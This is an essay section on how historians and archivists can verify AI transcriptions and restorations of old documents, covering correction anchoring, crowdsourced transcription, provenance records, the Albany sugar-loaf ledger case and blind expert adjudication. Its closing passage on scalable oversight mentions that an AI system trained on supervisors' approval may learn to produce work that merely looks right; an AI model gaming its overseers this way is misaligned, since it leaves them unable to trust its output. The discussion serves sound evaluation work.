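This is reassuring about large losses of quality, but Rijhwani and colleagues were measuring speed, and a small anchoring effect could fall within the 1% limit. The most experienced participant had corrected drafts for six of the nine pages. If a draft led that person and others to accept the same error, the comparison would not show it. Seven of the nine participants didn't know the language, so a wrong word could not mislead them by making sense.

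Studies of speech transcription have had mixed results. Sperber, Neubig and colleagues found that people produced considerably better transcripts when they started from an automatic one than when they typed from scratch. But *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) cites studies in which people correcting automatic transcripts removed only 30% to 50% of the errors, though they tended to fix the ones that most affected comprehension. The paper is about live captions, where correctors have only seconds to act, so an editor with a manuscript should catch more.

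Correcting a machine draft can produce a better text than transcribing from scratch, even if anchoring makes the corrector miss errors. Suppose someone has a CER of 2% when transcribing from scratch and overlooks half of the errors in a draft. A draft with a CER of 1.6% would end up at 0.8%, but one with a CER of 10% would end up at 5%. Drafts should therefore help most with documents that models already read well, though the errors left in those drafts may be harder to find than typing slips.

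Experiments on typing data from paper forms suggest that checking by eye is a weak safeguard. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to type 30 data sheets in one of three ways. One group typed everything twice and had a program compare the versions (double entry), another checked their typing against the sheets by eye, and the third typed everything once. Double entry was significantly more accurate than checking by eye. A report on four drug trials, *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, also recommends double entry, but found that correcting the errors had little effect on the trials' results. Data sheets require much less interpretation than old handwriting, so these studies are better evidence about mistakes from inattention than about disputed letters.

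FromThePage has tried to reduce anchoring through design. Bastida (2024), in *AI-Assist in FromThePage*, describes an early version that took drafts from Transkribus and used ChatGPT to correct them without access to the page image. Many of the corrections were plausible but wrong, so the program hid them and put a puzzled-face emoji in place of each passage ChatGPT had changed. Volunteers had to look at the image to fill the gaps, and they also had to delete a warning at the top of the page. In a first test, students liked having a draft but were less happy with the emoji. These results concern preferences and don't show whether the emoji made the transcriptions more accurate.

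### Volunteers who could see earlier readings

*Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription* (Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger experiment on the effect of seeing other people's text. Volunteers on the website Zooniverse transcribed letters by American anti-slavery campaigners. About 1,600 worked alone. A similar number could open earlier volunteers' readings of a line and submit them unchanged, edit them or ignore them. In both groups, a program combined the volunteers' versions into one text.

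An expert transcribed 19 pages for comparison. The text from volunteers who could see earlier readings was closer to the expert's on 14 pages, the text from volunteers working alone was closer on four, and one page was a tie. If the two methods were equally good, chance would give the first group an average advantage this large about 2% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests, because the 19 pages came from only five letters. Faults in the program that combined the versions also exaggerated the gap on some pages, and for one page the system had no text from the volunteers working alone. But the result held when Blickhan and colleagues left out the three pages with the largest gaps.

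When volunteers opened an earlier reading, they submitted it unchanged about 80% of the time. The earlier readings may have been right, or the volunteers may have accepted them too easily. The overall result suggests that the benefit of seeing earlier work outweighed any harm from accepting it too easily. One benefit was more complete transcripts, since many people working alone on a page of cramped handwriting did not attempt the difficult lines at the bottom.

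However, agreement is weaker evidence that a reading is right in the group whose volunteers did not work alone. Zooniverse treated a line as finished when, on average, at least three people agreed on each word. Among volunteers working alone, that required three separate readings. In the other group, it could be one person's reading that two others had accepted.

The experiment tested only drafts written by people. Zooniverse has since built a workflow in which volunteers correct machine transcriptions, so it could repeat the experiment with machine drafts and a group that transcribes from scratch.

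### What a published transcript should record

Readers can use an imperfect transcript safely if they know how it was made and checked. For every value, the Havana database records the model, its version, the date and whether a person has verified the reading. It also gives a confidence level for each field, because the model may be right about a prisoner's name but wrong about the sentence the prisoner received. The database keeps readings from the page and inferences from context in separate fields, along with the evidence for each inference. It adds corrections in sequence, so earlier readings remain visible.

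Applied to the account-book entry "Paid 15 li. to Mooss", a full record might look like this:

| What to record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version, date and instructions | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025, told to keep old spellings | If users learn that a version skips marginal notes, nobody knows which pages to recheck |
| Who checked it, and how | One editor, reading from the image to the text | Readers can't tell a proofread page from a raw one |
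| Conventions | Abbreviations and capitals kept, line breaks ignored | Editorial choices look like errors |
| Doubtful readings and alternatives | *Mooss*, possibly *Moose* | A search for the other form finds nothing |
| Inferences | Year 1601, from the heading two pages earlier | Historians cite an editor's inference as the clerk's words |
| Corrections | *51* changed to *15*, with the editor's name | Nobody can review the decision |

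A link to the image should accompany the record, since it lets readers judge a disputed word for themselves.

Software can do some of this record-keeping. According to FromThePage (2026), its platform logs every use of AI and records the draft's error rates, measured against the human-edited version. A robot icon in the page's history marks versions that began as AI drafts, and the reviewer has to remove a warning after checking the draft. A missing warning shows only that someone deleted it, so the record should also include what that person compared with the image. The logged error rates can be too low, because any mistake the reviewer overlooked counts as correct if the human version began as the draft.

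Recording alternative readings is more useful than marking a word as doubtful, especially since Youtie found that editors use doubt marks inconsistently. FromThePage has been transcribing the account books of Jeremiah White Graves with Gemini's help. Two entries in them may be the only written record of an enslaved man's name, which may be "Aubry" or "Caly". If the transcript gives only "Caly", a descendant searching for "Aubry" will not find him.

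## Checking a reading that may be better than the expert's

When a machine and a competent expert read a word differently, either may be wrong. To settle the dispute, historians need evidence that doesn't depend on trusting either reader.

### A loaf of sugar

*Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?* describes a test from October 2025, in which Humphries gave an unreleased Google model, later identified as Gemini 3, a photograph of a page from an Albany merchant's 1758 daybook. One entry reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1", where the price is 1 shilling and 4 pence and the total is 19 shillings and 1 penny. Humphries had told the model to transcribe the page exactly, but it wrote "14 lb 5 oz" instead of "145".

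This looks like invented text. But merchants sold sugar in hard cones, called loaves, and priced it by weight. A shilling was 12 pence, so the price was 16 pence a pound and the total 229 pence. There are 16 ounces in a pound, which gives

$$14\tfrac{5}{16}\ \text{lb} \times 16\text{d} = 229\text{d} = 19\text{s}\ 1\text{d}$$

If the clerk had meant 145 pounds of sugar, the total would have been more than £9.

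The exact balance is weaker evidence than it seems. At 16 pence a pound, each ounce cost one penny, so any total in whole pence matches some weight in whole ounces. The weight this total requires has the same digits as the clerk's number, in the same order, which is more persuasive.

The model's interpretation is therefore almost certainly right, but its transcription is wrong, because the clerk didn't write "lb" or "oz". The additions put seven extra characters into a 32-character line, which gives a CER of 22%. Misreading the weight as 115 would have given a CER of only 3%. A transcript can avoid this problem by recording readings and inferences separately, as the Havana database does. The released version of Gemini 3 could do this. It almost always wrote "14 5" with the original instructions, and it gave the correct weight in all 20 runs when Humphries asked for clarifications in square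 brackets.

Even the digits are slightly uncertain. Humphries first printed them as "145" and later as "14 5", and he calls the space ambiguous. One reader of his newsletter thought the 4 and 5 were a little further apart than the 1 and 4. A tiny mark above the 1 may stand for pounds. A checker can use the sum to work out what the number meant, but has to look at the page to tell whether the clerk left a space.

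### When a balanced sum is weak evidence

In a follow-up, *The Sugar Loaf Test*, Humphries reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 read the same entry as 15¼ pounds at 1s 3d. He calls this inconsistent because it comes to 228¾ pence instead of 229. But a clerk who rounded to whole pence would have entered 19s 1d for either reading, and this clerk seems to have rounded. Rum cost 4s 6d a gallon, so three-quarters of a gallon came to 40½ pence, but the page has 3s 5d, or 41 pence. Arithmetic therefore can't rule out GPT-5.1's reading. The best evidence against it is the handwriting, in which Humphries reads the price as 1/4 (1s 4d).

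GPT-5.1's output also included a note that the weight was inferred from the price and total. A weight inferred this way will fit the total regardless of what the clerk wrote. The same problem affects an entry for half a gallon of cordial at 2s 9d, where the clerk gave no price per gallon. Gemini supplied 5s 6d, which is reasonable, but the total can't confirm a price calculated from it. A sum can test a reading only if every figure was read from the page before the calculation.

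Clerks also made mistakes, so if a column doesn't add up, either the reader misread a figure or the clerk added wrongly. A model that changes a figure to make the column add up may erase the clerk's error, which a historian of bookkeeping would want to see.

Words can provide internal evidence too. A Greek tax receipt of AD 65 has a gap where the issuer's name stood, but he signed it as Germanos, so editors can restore the name. McGovern, Dolganov and colleagues (2026), in *Apollo Restore*, gave this receipt to six specialists in a timed test of their language model, which suggests text for gaps in Greek documents. Both specialists who used the model found the name, but only one of the four who worked without it did. Competent experts can overlook evidence on the page, at least when they are in a hurry.

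### Was the model reasoning?

Humphries thinks Gemini did something like the sugar calculation. But it might instead have learned from other ledgers that a loaf of sugar comes with a weight, or have seen the same price and total together before. He therefore tested Gemini with currencies nobody had ever used.

For one test, Humphries removed the unit prices and column totals from the image of the Albany page. He told Gemini that the amounts were in "snorks", "quants" and "kales", with 15 kales to a quant and 43 quants to a snork. Gemini followed this description in 11 of 20 runs. In the others, its response was instead that the amounts made sense only as pounds, shillings and pence. Humphries admits that his instructions were unclear.

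For the other test, Leddy wrote out a page of six entries in an invented currency with four units. Each entry lacked a quantity, a price or a total, and the model also had to work out how many of each unit made up the next. In 25 runs per model, Gemini 3 Pro did far better than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models at the time.

Much of that difference came from difficulty reading the page image. When Humphries gave GPT-5.1 the page as typed text, it consistently worked out the currency and filled five of the six gaps. The sixth was another loaf of sugar. The entry was for one loaf sold by the pound, so dividing the total by the price gave its weight, 10.5 pounds, but GPT-5.1 answered "1 loaf" or "10.5 loaves". Gemini always got this right.

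These results make it unlikely that Gemini was only repeating sums from its training data, although puzzles about unfamiliar number systems are common there. They are weaker evidence about the original entry. Humphries tried hundreds of times to reproduce the first output before Google released the model, and never succeeded. If the model detected a wider space before the 5, it had much less to work out. The reasoning that models write out is also a poor guide to how they reached an answer. Later tests on the ledger may be contaminated, because Google's announcement of the model's abilities, *Gemini 3 Pro*, includes a page from an eighteenth-century Albany merchant's book. Google doesn't say whether it is the same ledger.

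A historian can use the reading without settling any of this. The case for 14 lb 5 oz depends on the digits, the price and the total, which anyone can check, so it would be just as good if the model had guessed.

### Other copies, other records and new images

Most documents contain no sums to check a reading against, but some survive in more than one version. Notaries in medieval Bologna wrote a short note of each transaction before drawing up the full deed. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) prints both the note and the deed for a gift of land to a church in 1132. The same six witnesses appear in each, so a reader who couldn't make out a name in the deed could look for it in the note.

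The copies also differ in spelling. The deed places one field near the cross of *Piro*, and the note places it near the cross of *Pero*. Someone who used the note to "correct" the deed would identify the right place but transcribe its name incorrectly. A second copy is good evidence of what the scribe meant but weaker evidence of how he spelled it. If one copy was made from the other, both may also contain the same mistake.

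The deed's date can be checked because the deed gives the year both as 1132 and as the tenth indiction, meaning the tenth year in a repeating cycle of 15. The English translation printed with it gives 1136, which was the fourteenth year of the cycle, so the translation must be wrong. The note gives only the indiction, which fits 1117 and 1147 as well as 1132.

Records made by other people can expose errors that copies share. The list of Roman consuls cast doubt on the first reading of the Tolsum tablet, and family trees compiled by genealogists reveal wrong names in the US census. But an outside record shows what was true, which may differ from what the clerk wrote. A man baptized as "Moose" may still appear as "Mooss" in an account book.

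Historians used outside records and new images to redate some important Athenian decrees. *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, 2022) describes the dispute. Historians had dated the decrees before 446/5 BC because they contain an old form of the letter sigma, which supposedly went out of use in that year. Those dates conflicted with literary accounts of Athenian policy, but few historians questioned the rule about sigma. In 1990, enhanced photographs and laser scanning of the stone confirmed that one of the decrees, concerning the city of Egesta, dated from 418 BC, not 458.

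Assael and colleagues then trained a model called Ithaca on other Greek inscriptions, leaving out the disputed decrees. It dated the decrees to 421 BC on average, close to the revised dates. This is useful support because Ithaca used only the wording, not the shape of the sigma. It isn't fully independent, since scholars had dated the inscriptions Ithaca was trained on, sometimes from letter shapes.

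Researchers can also use new images to decide between a model's reading and an editor's. In 2026, researchers digitally unrolled a philosophical papyrus from Herculaneum that the eruption of Vesuvius had carbonised in AD 79. For one damaged phrase, its editors suggested "we are by nature base" or "to do as is in our nature". Apollo Restore ranked "we are by nature diverse" first, which suits the vocabulary of other Herculaneum papyri. McGovern and colleagues then changed one letter earlier in the sentence, turning *ta* into *to*, an alternative that the editors had mentioned in a note. With that change, the model ranked "to do as is in our nature" first, and the images strongly supported both that phrase and *to*.

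The model's first suggestion was plausible but probably wrong, because it depended on a doubtful letter outside the gap. McGovern and colleagues say that the model improved the published text. It did help show that two suggestions the editors had already made belonged together, but the best evidence for them came from the images. Images cannot provide such evidence where the surface of a papyrus is lost.

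### Letting experts judge blind

An expert who knows which reading came from a machine may favour or distrust it for that reason, so in blind adjudication the judges see both readings without being told who made them. McGovern and colleagues used this method to compare restorations of gaps in papyri and inscriptions, including only cases where Apollo Restore's first suggestion differed from the editor's published restoration. For documentary papyri, the experts preferred the editor's version in 55.2% of judgements and the model's in 16.0%, and rated them equal in 20.7%. The results for inscriptions were similar.

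Experts preferred the editors' restorations in most of the disputes. But in more than a third, they considered the model's restoration at least as good, and a scorer that accepted only the editor's text would have marked it wrong.

The paper's summary gives a more flattering figure, that experts judged the model at least as good as the editors in 77% of cases. That figure includes the 63% of gaps where the model and the editor had the same text, which the experts didn't judge. They judged the model at least as good in 36.7% of the remaining 37%, which brings the total to 77%.

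The judges could assess only plausibility, because the original letters are missing. They may have preferred a common formula to an unusual phrase that the scribe wrote. Some may also have recognised the published version and so known which reading was the editor's.

Blind adjudication can provide better evidence about handwriting that survives, because judges can compare both readings with the ink. An archive could do it like this:

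1. Put both transcriptions into the same conventions, so that a bracket or a modern spelling doesn't reveal the machine's version.
2. Show the judges an image of each disputed place, with the two readings in random order.
3. Have at least two judges decide separately, and let them answer "neither" or "impossible to tell".
4. Include a random sample of places where the two readings agree, to estimate how many errors they share.

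The disputed places alone show which transcription is more accurate, because a shared error adds one to both error counts and leaves the difference unchanged. Suppose an expert and a machine differ on 260 characters, and the machine is right on 150, the expert on 90 and neither on 20. The machine then has 60 fewer errors than the expert, however many errors they share. If judges pick the wrong side at random in a tenth of the 240 disputes where one side is right, they will still find the machine ahead, by about 48 on average.

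### Hiding letters that survive

Researchers can also test a model without judges by hiding letters that are still legible, asking the model to predict them, and comparing its answer with the original. Assael and colleagues tested Ithaca this way, hiding one to ten characters of Greek inscriptions. Its first suggestion was exactly right 62% of the time, and the right answer was among its first 20 suggestions 78% of the time. Two graduate students in ancient history got 25% right on their own and 72% right when they could see Ithaca's suggestions. Assael and colleagues warn that this isn't a direct comparison between historians and software, partly because the students were not yet established specialists.

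Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) introduces a successor for Latin inscriptions. Aeneas had the right answer among its first 20 suggestions for 73% of gaps of up to ten characters, and for 58% when the gap's length was unknown. Having the right answer somewhere on a list of 20 is a low standard. *The emperor’s new clothes* (2025), a critical blog post, discusses a demonstration on an undamaged altar from Mainz, in which the researchers hid the words *loci pro*. Aeneas ranked the correct words second, after a blank that made nonsense of the text. A newer system for Greek, *Stoicheia* (2026), gets about 72% of hidden gaps in inscriptions right with its first suggestion.

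These tests are good for comparing models and showing whether their suggestions help historians. An archive could use a similar test to see how a transcription model behaves when it can't read something, by covering a clearly written word in a photograph and running the model on the altered image. If the model transcribes the covered word anyway, it is taking the word from context or memory, and may do the same wherever the ink has faded.

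### Why lost letters are different

A high score on hidden letters doesn't show that a model's restorations of lost text are correct, partly because the gaps in these tests are often easier than real ones. In McGovern and colleagues' test data, about 69% of the gaps were only one to three characters, and editors can usually restore those without help. Apollo Restore's first suggestion was right for 60% of gaps of up to ten characters in documentary papyri. When every gap length up to 20 characters counted equally, accuracy fell to 43%, and without information about the length it fell to 33%.

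Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in the Bologna documents, which had never been public, so existing models could not have trained on them. They trained Aeneas further on some of the documents and tested it on others. The table shows how often its first suggestion was exactly right.

| Hidden text | Length known | Length unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 characters | 72% | 42% |
| More than 7 characters | 29% | 6% |
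| In the opening formulas of deeds | 68% | 38% |
| In the notaries' notes | 41% | 19% |

Deeds open with stock phrases and dates in a fixed form, whereas the notes are mostly names, places and terms. A historian is more likely to need the missing part of a note, where the model does worse. Suppose a model restores 70% of formulaic passages and 30% of others. If four-fifths of the passages hidden for the test are formulaic, it will score 62%. If only half of the passages actually lost are formulaic, it will restore 50% of the lost passages.

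Researchers randomly choose which letters to hide when testing a model, but real damage isn't random. In the Bologna documents, the gaps that experts could not restore were longer on average than the ones they could restore. People also defaced some inscriptions deliberately, so a name may be missing because of whose it was. Testing a model on names that nobody wanted to remove can't show how well it would restore a name that someone removed on purpose.

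Comparing a model's restoration with an editor's can't show which is right. Zhang and colleagues decided against scoring on real gaps because nobody can be sure that a restoration matches the lost text. Ithaca's training texts also included restorations by earlier scholars, so its agreement with editors may partly reflect what it learned from them. Assael and colleagues reply that Ithaca's restorations are suggestions for scholars to evaluate, not certainties. That is a fair defence of using it to generate ideas, but its agreement with an editor still isn't independent confirmation.

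Even if the damage were random and the accuracy carried over exactly, a score of 70% would mean only that about 70% of restorations were correct across many gaps. An editor would still need other evidence, such as a second copy or a missing fragment, to tell whether a particular restoration was correct.

### A similar problem in AI research

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising AI on work that its supervisors can't reliably judge. An editor faces a similar problem when a machine's reading may be better than the editor's own. In both cases, it helps to find a part of the work that someone can check without being able to do the rest, as anyone can check the sugar sum without deciphering the page. Known-answer tests have the same weakness in both fields, because a method that passes them may still fail on the questions that matter.

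Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that AI is best suited to historical problems whose solutions can be clearly proved or disproved. One of his examples is a German army Enigma message from July 1941 that codebreakers had been unable to read until OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved it. People can check such a solution because the right machine settings turn meaningless letters into readable text. Specialists still don't fully understand how the model solved it, or where it found copies of the archive files it cited.

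The same model also analysed a book by the Elizabethan occultist John Dee, written in a supposed angelic language, and concluded that most of it was nonsense. Breen finds this conclusion convincing, but there is no decoded message to confirm it.

The comparison fails because a manuscript reading can usually be checked against the original. If two readers dispute a word, a third can examine the same ink. A research plan or forecast written by AI has no such original, and the only sure test may be to carry out the plan or wait for the event. A system trained on its supervisors' approval may also learn to produce work that looks right to them, but editors can still check its transcription against the page if the writing survives.
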